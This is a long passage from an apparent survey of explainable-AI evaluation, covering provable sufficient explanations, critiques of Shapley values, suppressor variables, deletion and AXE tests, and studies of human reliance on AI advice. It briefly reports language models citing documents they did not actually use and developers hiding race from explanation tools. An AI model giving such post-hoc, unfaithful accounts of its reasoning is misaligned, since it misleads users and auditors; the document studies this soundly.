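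Additive models can't represent interactions between features, such as a rule that debt matters only when income is low. Refaeli and colleagues proved that if a model's components may each depend on several features, the problem's complexity returns to Σ₂ᴾ. This holds even if each component depends on at most a fixed number of features, however many the whole model has.

Their three-feature example illustrates the problem but isn't the proof. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the class is positive if f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃) is at least zero. The input is (1, 0, 1), and the proposed explanation fixes the first and third features.

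| x₂ | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is positive either way, so the explanation is sufficient. But adding the worst value of each component gives −2 − 2 = −4, which wrongly implies that the class could change. The two worst cases need different values of x₂, just as the bound on the max function did. When components share features, ranking the features by damage and adding up the damage no longer works.

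Refaeli and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this. One is to restrict how much the components overlap. The other is to use the pessimistic sum as the test that explanations must pass, a condition they call strong sufficiency. Every strongly sufficient explanation is sufficient, but the example shows that some sufficient explanations fail the stricter test. The number of rounds of verifier queries then grows only linearly, and an optimisation solver chooses the set. Across nine benchmarks, their explanations were much smaller than those produced by deletion, and the models were more accurate than purely additive ones.

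### Choices that the proof does not settle

The explanation depends on the radius, which someone has to choose. Wu and colleagues describe a handwritten zero whose class could not change if every pixel varied by 1%. At that radius the empty set is sufficient, so the explanation contains no pixels. At a very large radius, almost every pixel may be necessary. The largest digit network in the FaVeX tests had been trained to withstand changes of 0.2, which may be why De Palma and colleagues explained it at 0.25. Wu and colleagues colour each pixel by the radius at which it starts to matter and let the user decide. This at least makes the choice visible, whereas the spread of LIME's random points rarely appears beside its scores.

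The region also contains inputs that could never occur. In the breast-cancer example, a feature with the value 0.2 can fall to −0.4, although the underlying measurements are never negative. This doesn't make the explanation false, because a guarantee for every input in the region covers the realistic ones. But the explanation can include a feature it doesn't need, if the only counterexample to leaving that feature out is an input no real patient could have.

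A proof that covers unrealistic inputs as well as realistic ones makes it harder for a dishonest developer to hide what a model uses. The lender hid its model's use of race from SHAP by having the model treat inconsistent application forms differently. But the model would accept the refused applicant if her race were changed and her financial figures stayed the same. No set of features that leaves out race is therefore sufficient for the refusal, so every proved explanation has to include it. The lender could avoid this only by choosing a region in which race doesn't vary, and anyone who saw the stated region would notice.

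A proved explanation can be too large to read. For example, one with 457 pixels covers more than half of a digit image. De Palma and colleagues suggest looking first at the pixels with counterexamples, which in one of their images show a recognisable change from one digit to another. This helps, but 207 scattered pixels are still hard to interpret.

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, attribute part of the problem to what explanations are required to show. A sufficient explanation has to rule out every other class, so the class that is easiest to reach can determine which pixels it includes. For a stop sign, the easiest class to reach might be "no passing", while the dangerous mistake would be "60 kph". Their method, ViTaX, ranks pixels by their influence towards the dangerous class, then finds how many of the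 top-ranked ones can vary without making that class overtake "stop". It lists the pixels that may change, which is the reverse of the usual explanation. Wang and colleagues say the guarantee shows that the classification persists, but their basic condition compares only two classes, so the network could still switch to "no passing".

When several minimal explanations exist, the order of deletion determines which one is found, so a lender who picks the order can choose between {income} and {debt, years}. A regulator could fix the order in advance or require all the minimal explanations, though a model can have very many of them.

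### The dispute over Shapley values

Listing all the minimal explanations would also show which features appear in at least one of them. The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues call these features relevant and the rest irrelevant. They argue that Shapley values, as SHAP defines them, can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example. A model has two features, each 0 or 1. Its output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees that output, and x₂ is irrelevant.

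For the Shapley values, start from the average output over all four inputs, which is 0.75. Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 0.25, and revealing x₂ afterwards changes nothing. Revealing x₂ first raises it to 1.25, a gain of 0.5, and revealing x₁ afterwards lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. Averaging the two orders gives

φ₁ = (0.25 − 0.25) / 2 = 0

φ₂ = (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25

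In this two-feature example, the feature that determines the output scores zero, and only the irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in trained models.

Shapley values can be defended on the grounds that they measure something different from sufficient explanations. In the example, the scores correctly divide the 0.25 gap between this output and the average, and x₁ scores zero because its two effects cancel. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this defence but argues that a zero score for a decisive feature would mislead people whatever its technical meaning.

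The calculation is correct, and none of Lundberg and Lee's properties implies that a feature with a zero score has no influence. But many people who see a zero will conclude that the feature didn't matter, and in this example they would be wrong. This is a good reason not to use SHAP to decide which features can be ignored, but a weaker reason to stop using it to split a prediction's difference from the average among the features.

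The group's more recent work is milder than its early titles suggest. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to SHAP's use of expected outputs, not to Shapley values themselves. The group proposes valuing each set of features by sufficiency instead. In a simple version, a set has a value of 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the example, that gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies how much each fact in a database contributes to a query's answer, suggests other measures derived from Shapley values that might fix the same problem.

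Calculating a sufficiency-based score exactly takes a lot of computation, because it requires checking which sets of features are sufficient, and each check on a neural network can require a verifier. Létoffé and colleagues also consider explanations based on a sample of the model's behaviour. These do not need a verifier, but they are not guaranteed to hold for inputs outside the sample.

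## Testing explanations against known answers

A verifier can sometimes prove that a sufficient explanation is true, but most explanations are not precise enough to prove. They are also hard to test. Researchers can test a classifier by comparing its outputs with the correct labels, but nobody has a list of correct explanations for a real model. *Unifying VXAI* notes that writing one would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what people need the explanation to learn. So when a heatmap looks odd, people can't tell whether the model or the explanation is wrong. Experts can't settle this alone because, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a model may rely on a real pattern that no expert has noticed, and an expert might then reject a correct explanation.

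Researchers can test an explanation in two ways. They can build data or a model for which they already know the right explanation, or they can derive a prediction from the explanation and compare it with what the model does.

### Answer keys made to order

Researchers can test explanation methods on data to which they have added the important features themselves. One benchmark that Haufe and colleagues describe adds artificial lesions to brain scans, so its makers know which pixels matter. A method that misses the lesions has a problem, but finding them is weaker evidence that a method works, since no artificial dataset reproduces everything about real data.

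The answer key also describes features of the data, which may not be the features the model learned to use. If a network classified those scans by an accidental cue, an explanation that correctly identified the cue would score poorly. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) objects to fixed keys for this reason.

Researchers often use a linear model's coefficients as the answer key. In the lender's formula, these are 1 for income, −2 for debt and 3 for years in the job, so years ranks first by size and income last. The refused applicant's Shapley values were −10 for income, −4 for debt and −3 for years, which gives the reverse order. They would get the worst possible mark for ranking even though every one of them is correct, because the coefficients are gradients, which measure how much the score changes per unit of each input, while Shapley values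 measure how much each input moved this applicant's score from the baseline.

### A feature that helps without being informative

Haufe and colleagues use a tiny example to show how far a score can mislead:

X₁ = Y − X₂

Y is the thing to predict, and X₂ has no relation to it. To put numbers on this, let Y be 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, in equal numbers, and let X₂ be a disturbance that averages zero. X₁ carries information about the illness, but the disturbance contaminates it. The best model adds the two features:

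f(X₁, X₂) = X₁ + X₂ = Y

This is right every time. A model that had only X₂ would do no better than guessing.

An ill patient with a disturbance of 3 has an X₁ of −2, and the model correctly returns −2 + 3 = 1. The gradient is (1, 1), which gives both features equal credit. Shapley values that compare each feature separately with its average are −2 for X₁ and 3 for X₂. A doctor who read those scores would think that X₂ was evidence for illness and X₁ was evidence against it, even though X₂ alone can't be used to tell who is ill.

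Statisticians call a feature like X₂ a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues suggest a realistic example, a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. Lighting or weather can be suppressor variables in photographs.

They propose a minimum standard called the statistical association property. A method that gives feature j the score eⱼ has this property if

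eⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are statistically dependent

For scores estimated from data, "≠ 0" means significantly different from zero. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out algebraically what many methods do with a similar pair of noisy features. Drawing on this and earlier work, Haufe and colleagues list the following methods as giving credit to suppressors:

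- gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation
- LIME, SHAP and Shapley values in general, although for Shapley values the result can depend on how the method treats absent features
- counterfactual explanations
- permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures how much worse the model does
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies

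In the simulations of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Anchors failed too.

A method called Pattern passes this test. For a linear model, it scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, so in the example X₁ gets 1 and X₂ gets 0. Later versions extend the idea to some non-linear models.

The property can't be the whole standard, because a method that scored every feature zero would have it. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient, but for some purposes it may not be necessary either. If two fair coins are tossed and Y is 1 when they land differently, neither coin alone is related to Y. A method with the property must therefore score both coins zero, although together they determine Y completely. Haufe and colleagues mention that people hope explanations will uncover links between a disease and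 an interaction of several genes, and requiring the property could rule out the right answer there.

### Right about the model, wrong about the world

One objection is that the model does add X₂, with a weight of 1, so an explanation that left it out would misdescribe the formula. If faithfulness means agreement with the model, the gradient is faithful, and the doctor was wrong to read it as a statement about illness.

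Haufe and colleagues reply that people want explanations for purposes that depend on the data as well as the model. A doctor who sees a high score for an irrelevant feature may reject a good model. A regulator who sees a high score for race can't tell whether the model penalizes people by race or uses race to correct a distortion in another feature. They also question what "using a feature" means. In the world, when X₂ rises by 1, X₁ falls by 1 and the output stays the same. The gradient instead measures the effect of raising X₂ while holding X₁ fixed. For the patient above, that change would give a total of 2, which no patient can have.

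The objection holds for some readers and the reply for others. A refused applicant needs to know which entries would change the lender's output, and a suppressor may well be one of them. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs the same kind of answer. The doctor needs to know what the feature indicates about the disease, which even a fully accurate account of the formula doesn't provide. Reading the formula directly doesn't help either, because the same weights of 1 and 1 would mean something different if the two features were independent. Models that are readable by design therefore have the same problem.

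It is less clear how much suppressors matter in practice. Haufe and colleagues hold that suppressors are widespread in real data, but according to the 2021 simulation study, their effect on explanations is hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields.

### Deleting the features that matter

Without an answer key, a tester can check a prediction. If an explanation gives some features high scores, removing them should change the output a lot. Deletion tests of faithfulness remove or scramble the top-ranked features and measure the change. For tables of data, a common version is the prediction gap on important features, or PGI:

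PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ is x with its top n features randomly altered

A companion measure, PGU, alters the lowest-ranked features instead, and there a small change is the good result.

Deleting features creates unrealistic inputs. Setting the refused applicant's income to zero, for example, describes someone who has held a steady job for five years but has no income. The model's output may then reflect this unusual combination more than the importance of income. Anani and colleagues encountered a similar problem when deleting a meaningless grid of pixels changed a network's prediction. Some testers retrain the model on the altered inputs after each deletion, but then they are testing a different model.

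Suppressors also pass deletion tests. Suppose X₂ in the example has a variance of 9. Without X₂, the model returns X₁, and its average squared error rises from 0 to 9. Without X₁, the error rises to 10. By this test, X₂ is 90% as important as X₁, although only X₁ provides information about illness.

Rawal and colleagues add that such tests can favour the methods they resemble. Many of them check how well a straight line built from the scores e predicts the model at altered inputs z near x:

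average over z of [f(z) − f(x) − e · (z − x)]²

Anyone who knows how the tester picks z can choose the e that minimizes this quantity. If z comes from ordinary random noise, that e is a form of LIME. As the noise shrinks, e approaches the gradient, and a different choice of z leads to SHAP. A good result may therefore mean only that the method and the test alter inputs in the same way. In experiments on four datasets, PGI and PGU also ranked purely random scores highly.

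### Predicting the output from real cases

An explanation should help people predict a model's answers. Saliency maps do poorly by this standard. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) cite one experiment in which people who saw the maps predicted a network's answers no better than people who didn't, and another in which they did only slightly better.

AXE, the measure that Rawal and colleagues propose, automates the same idea without inventing any inputs:

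1. Take the n features with the largest scores, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Find the k real cases closest to x on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for x from its outputs for those cases.
4. Compare the prediction with the real output, and average over the dataset.

They illustrate it with a model that returns 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. The data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For the input (2, 2), an explanation that names x₁ leads to neighbours that all have output 1, so it scores about 1, while one that names x₂ leads to a mixture of ones and zeros, so it scores about 0.5.

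PGI has trouble with this easy case. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, x₁ practically never crosses zero, so PGI is zero for both explanations. With a standard deviation of 2, x₁ crosses 16% of the time, but many of the altered points fall in the gaps between clusters. A tester who doesn't know the right answer has no good way to choose the standard deviation.

The main test used the models that hide discrimination by sex or race from LIME or SHAP. Each model based its decisions on a single protected feature, so the correct explanation was known. Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature and others naming a harmless decoy. A measure failed if it didn't score the true explanations above every kind of decoy.

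| Dataset | Manipulated models | AXE failures | PGI failures | PGU failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bank clients | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| American defendants | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Crime in American communities | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

True explanations scored between 0.955 and 1 on AXE, while decoys scored between 0.68 and 0.77. On PGI, the decoy for one of the bank models scored 0.148 and the true explanation scored 0.032. The developer's trick exploits unrealistic inputs, so it can fool tests that rely on them.

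This is good evidence that AXE resists that trick, but the setting is easy for AXE because looking up neighbours on one feature is ideal for a model that uses only one. A bigger weakness is that AXE ignores signs. In the diabetes case where LIME and SHAP disagreed about body mass index, integrated gradients agreed with LIME. AXE scored SHAP at 1.0 and integrated gradients at 0.8. With five neighbours, that gap amounts to one patient, and the SHAP explanation would still have scored 1.0 with every sign reversed.

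AXE also gives a low score to any explanation that names only a suppressor. Patients with similar values of X₂ are half ill and half healthy, so an explanation that names only X₂ scores no better than chance, even though the model adds X₂ in every prediction. This scoring suits the doctor but would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether race enters the formula.

### How researchers and practitioners test

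Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. In 77% of them, the main contribution was a new method. Only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Testing is therefore fairly common, but few papers define exactly what a good explanation is.

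These figures are rough. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. With so small a sample, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. A 12% error rate is also as large as the 11% reported for papers with formal definitions, so the real share could be quite different. The 56% figure counts claims regardless of how strong the tests behind them were. Only about a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanations.

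User studies appeared in 11% of the papers. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share far lower, so the figure probably depends a lot on which papers and studies one counts. A user study mostly measures whether an explanation helps people, and a false explanation can still persuade them.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 people who had used explanation methods. Fifteen (44.1%) said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. About a third had used a quantitative measure. Five had not checked correctness but assumed the explanations were right because they matched their expectations. Yet three-quarters thought the methods had helped them significantly or moderately.

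The paper often calls these respondents practitioners, but 70.6% worked in academia and only six in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been keener to take part. Even if the 34 had been a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. It is still striking that a group of mostly researchers had this much trouble.

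### Claims that could turn out false

Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) complain in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* that the field lacks clear criteria for when an explanation is wrong, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for a bad one. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a simple criterion: a claim is falsifiable if some experiment could refute it.

The explanation "Your income was an important factor" cannot be tested, because the lender could stand by it whatever it decided. A testable explanation would be "We refuse everyone who owes £10,000, has five years in the job and earns less than £45,000", since a single applicant with that debt and job history who got the loan on £44,000 would prove it false. Tests of language models' accounts of themselves also depend on finding a claim that could be proved false.

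Researchers need to turn a heatmap into a prediction before they can test it. Leavitt and Morcos describe a map that highlights a cat's ears, leading a viewer to conclude that the ears matter most to the network. They want researchers to state beforehand which results would support a claim and which would count against it. For the cat, a researcher could predict that covering the ears will lower the "cat" score more than covering an equal area elsewhere, in at least 80 of 100 photographs. Both covered pictures look unnatural, so that alone can't explain the whole difference between their scores. Without a prediction like this, the map proves little, because some methods produce much the same map for a network with random weights. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) proposes a similar approach for medical images, in which researchers slide a window over the image to test separate parts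 of an explanation.

The explainer also must not control the outcome. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* bases the test on something the explanation cannot influence. A lender that chose which past decisions to release could protect its £45,000 claim by leaving out the exceptions.

A test can satisfy all this and still fail to separate two rival explanations. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender. One of the model's internal units switches on whenever it chooses the masculine form for a doctor. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, "this unit detects doctors" and "this unit detects men" fit the data equally well. The first would mean that the model assumes doctors are male, and the second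 would not. More sentences that fit this pattern can't show which explanation is right, but a sentence about a woman doctor or a man with another job could.

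## Explanations that let a reader check the answer

The tests so far check whether an explanation is true of the model. For example, a proof that an applicant's income alone guarantees her refusal shows why the lender's formula refused her, but not whether she would have repaid the loan. People who have to act on a model's answer often care more about whether it is right, and an explanation can help them check this even if it doesn't describe the model at all.

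Suppose a program picks one of a maze's four exits and highlights a route to it. Anyone can check the answer by tracing the route. If the route never crosses a wall, the exit is right, even if the route doesn't faithfully show how the program chose it. The program may have searched forwards from the start, searched backwards from the exit or looked the answer up.

### Citations for answers the model already had

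Cited sources can also let a reader check an answer. Many language-model systems retrieve documents, write an answer and cite a document for each statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model might produce "The capital of Germany is Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that agrees. A reader who opens the document can confirm the answer but can't tell whether the model used the document to produce it.

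To see how often this happens, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model trained to cite sources, and added them to retrieved documents that the model hadn't cited. The model then cited the altered document in 57% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on a smaller model, with a control for citations that would have appeared anyway. They found rates of 9% to 15% on three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia and 3% on questions answered from web pages. The two results aren't directly comparable, partly because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the phrase reappeared.

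In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. Its citation then changed from an article about Ledger to a summary of a Batman cartoon that never mentions him. A reader who opened the summary would find no support for the correct answer, while the article about Ledger would confirm it whether or not the model had used that article. To let a reader check an answer, a citation has to be correct and its source trustworthy, but it doesn't have to be faithful.

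### Fok and Weld's theory

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make checking the answer the centre of a general theory. It concerns a person who receives a recommendation from an AI, perhaps with an explanation, and makes the final decision. The argument runs as follows:

1. The person and the AI should together decide better than either would alone.
2. To achieve this, the person has to recognise when a particular recommendation is wrong.
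3. An explanation helps with this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation with less effort than solving the task.
4. Most explanations don't allow this, and for most tasks no explanation could.
5. Most explanations therefore don't improve joint decisions.

Many explanations that appear to succeed do not improve on letting the AI decide alone. If an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation that makes them trust it more will raise their accuracy, but the AI would be more accurate still if it decided alone.

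Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and the person can always tell when it is right and solves the remaining cases herself with accuracy h. Their joint accuracy is

a + (1 − a)h

Fok and Weld give the example of an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time, working with a person who is right 80% of the time. Together they reach 82%, so even an inaccurate classifier can help if a person can check its answers. If checking an answer takes effort v, solving the task takes effort s, and the classifier's accuracy is a, then checking first takes v + (1 − a)s on average. This is less than s only if v < a × s, so checking this classifier's answers saves effort only if a check takes less than a tenth of the effort of solving the task.

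Most explanations fail to let a reader check the answer because they describe what influenced the model. Fok and Weld contrast two highlighted texts. In the first, a system supports the answer that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm by highlighting the sentence in a trusted biography that states it, so the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. In the second, it supports the answer that a film review is positive by highlighting praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, so the reader has to read all of it to check the answer.

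An explanation can also expose a serious mistake, for example by highlighting a mark outside the lung on a scan for lung cancer. Fok and Weld accept that this sometimes helps but expect it to be rare, because models often make mistakes for believable reasons. A bad reason doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, so the person still has to work out the answer.

They support the theory with 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation didn't let people check the AI's answer, and the person and AI together failed to outperform the better of the two working alone. In five, the explanation did allow checking, and the pair outperformed both. In the other three, the pair outperformed both without a checkable explanation, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

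The apparently perfect match is less convincing because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were published, and some of those decisions were close. For example, two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, but Fok and Weld counted the written explanations as checkable only in the one where people could interact with the AI.

### What a check costs

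Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, provide better evidence because they directly varied how much effort checking took. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The suggestions didn't come from a real model, so there was no model for the explanations to be faithful to. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

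In mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, a highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. It reduced overreliance in mazes 50 squares wide, which are slow to solve but still fairly quick to check. With the same kind of route given as written directions ("left, up, right"), people did no better than with no explanation. This comparison is the most informative because the two formats carry the same information and differ mainly in how much work they take to check.

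People also checked more when mistakes were easier to see or when correct answers earned more money. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. Overreliance also fell when each correctly solved maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make, rather than an unavoidable bias.

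The mazes were a favourable case, however, because every wrong suggestion came with a route that visibly went through a wall. A real model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that contains no obvious mistake.

### Fluent explanations and stated probabilities

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. They divided 100 science and engineering students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten puzzles. One group worked alone, and the other four saw an AI's answers, six right and four wrong. One of these four groups also saw explanations by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and another saw the probability that a specialised image network assigned each option.

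Students with the written explanations rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for students with the probabilities. Each group had 20 students, who each saw four wrong answers, so these rates correspond to about 13 and 30 successes out of 80. The variation across the four AI-assisted groups was not statistically significant (p = .055). Even a significant result wouldn't have shown that the explanations caused the lower rate, because the two groups also received answers from different models, on puzzles chosen separately for each group.

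Overall accuracy was 24.6% without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four groups that had it, which did not differ significantly. The AI alone would have scored 60%. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation barely changed accuracy, at 48.8%, but raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

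A third experiment had the opposite result for written explanations. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were again right 60% of the time.

| What students saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
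| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

These differences were significant, and only the group with ChatGPT-5's explanations beat the AI's own 60%. No group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether this group also beat unaided students. ChatGPT-5 wrote a sentence or two about every answer option, which students could compare with the question. A description of a visual pattern is harder to match to the picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest this difference as one possible cause, but the experiments also used different models, and ChatGPT-5 often gave high probabilities to wrong answers.

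The LSAT result seems to conflict with Fok and Weld's theory, because they had classed written explanations of logical reasoning questions as not checkable. The theory needs a measure of how checkable an explanation is that doesn't depend on whether the explanation helped. Without one, they could reply that ChatGPT-5's explanations were checkable and older ones were not. If anyone can reclassify an explanation once it turns out to help, no experiment can refute the theory.

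Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, come close to providing one. They sort a model's answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether raters judge it correctly before they see the model's justification. The score is the average, across the four groups, of how often raters judge correctly with the justification:

v = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

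TP and FP are the right and wrong answers that raters accepted, and FN and TN are the right and wrong answers that they rejected. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters and found that more accurate models tended to score lower. In one model, training on people's preferences between answers lowered v_FP on school arithmetic from 0.717 to 0.602. They suspect that this training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. They also asked 19 students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each student made eight judgments under each condition, so the gap is about four judgments out of 152. The justifications weren't much help, but a gap this small isn't good evidence that they did harm.

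### Showing evidence without an argument

Showing people source material may be safer than showing them a model's argument about it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge the accuracy of AI-written sentences, concentrating on 280 about which their fact-checking model had low confidence. When the model's verdict was right, showing people its search results and selected quotations, but not the verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% unaided. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the model was right, but lowered it to significantly below the unaided level when the model was wrong.

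As people gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. This fits the condition v < a × s, because practice reduces the effort of solving the task, so checking the answer saves less.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that people who received relevant passages checked AI-generated answers about as well as people who had the whole document, and faster. People who received a language model's explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate.

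Higher accuracy doesn't always mean that people are catching the AI's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to hard questions, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller rise was not significant. The gain came mostly from people adopting the AI's correct suggestions.

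A reader's ability to check an answer also depends on what they know. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Among laypeople, written explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians didn't show this pattern, perhaps because they could compare the explanation with what they saw.

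Evidence helps readers check an answer only if they look at it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes earlier findings that few people open the sources behind AI answers. Its own fact-checking experiment had more encouraging results. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the explanations didn't increase overreliance, and participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

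### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check the answers to some problems. Fok and Weld compare the maze route to a solution of the three-colouring problem, which asks whether each point in a network can have one of three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can take exponential time, but a computer can check one by looking at each link once. A faulty colouring doesn't prove that no valid one exists, just as a route through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

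Formal proofs also let a reader check answers in mathematics and software. A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If a model writes a proof and the checker accepts it, the theorem holds even if the model was guessing or its developer wanted to deceive. The proof doesn't have to resemble how the model found it. The reader doesn't have to follow the proof either, so fluent wording can't mislead them.

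The reader still has to trust the checker and understand the statement the proof establishes. Suppose a model writes a program to sort a list, with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A proof checker can't detect this omission, because the proof of the weaker statement is valid.

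### Why decisions about people are different

Few decisions about people have provable answers. Whether an applicant will default on a loan depends partly on events that aren't on her form, such as falling ill or losing her job. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. No explanation based on the forms could verify both outcomes in advance. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid.

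This also makes it hard to score people's reliance on the AI. In the experiments on mazes and puzzles, accepting a wrong answer counts as a mistake. By that standard, a loan officer who followed the same advice on the two identical applications would be right once and wrong once. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the officer had good reason to expect the AI to be more accurate than her own judgment.

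Other questions have no demonstrably correct answer, even once the outcome is known. For example, people can agree on every fact about an applicant and still disagree about how much risk of default justifies a refusal, because that is a question of policy.

The applicant can still check parts of such a decision. If the lender publishes its formula, she can recalculate her score and confirm that it is below the threshold. She can also compare the income on file with her payslips. These checks show that the lender applied its rule correctly to accurate data, but not that the rule is good.

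Fok and Weld limit their theory to people who use an AI's advice to make a decision, and they accept that explanations of a model's reasoning can help with debugging and audits. An applicant who is refused a loan is closer to an auditor than to a loan officer. She can't prove that she would have repaid, so to challenge the refusal she may need to show that the model used her race or an incorrect figure for her income. To show that, she needs an explanation that accurately describes how the model reached its decision.

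## Explanations of language models, from their own words and from their circuits

If a language model refuses an applicant, she can ask it why. The reply is a self-explanation, the model's account in words of why it gave an answer. A self-explanation can also come before the answer, as a chain of thought, the reasoning steps that many models write out first. Researchers can also look inside the network for a circuit, a subset of its components that they claim carries out the task. Unlike a circuit, which few people can read, a self-explanation is readable by anyone, but either can be unstable or wrong.

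### What changes when the explanation is text

The earlier measures of stability rely on the distance ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖, which can't be computed directly when the explanations are paragraphs of text. A tester has to extract something comparable from each explanation, such as a rating or the factor given as most important. For text inputs, a small change also has to mean a change of wording that preserves the meaning. The number of changed characters is a poor guide, because "I earn £30,000" means the same as "My salary is thirty thousand pounds" but differs by only one character from "I earn £80,000".

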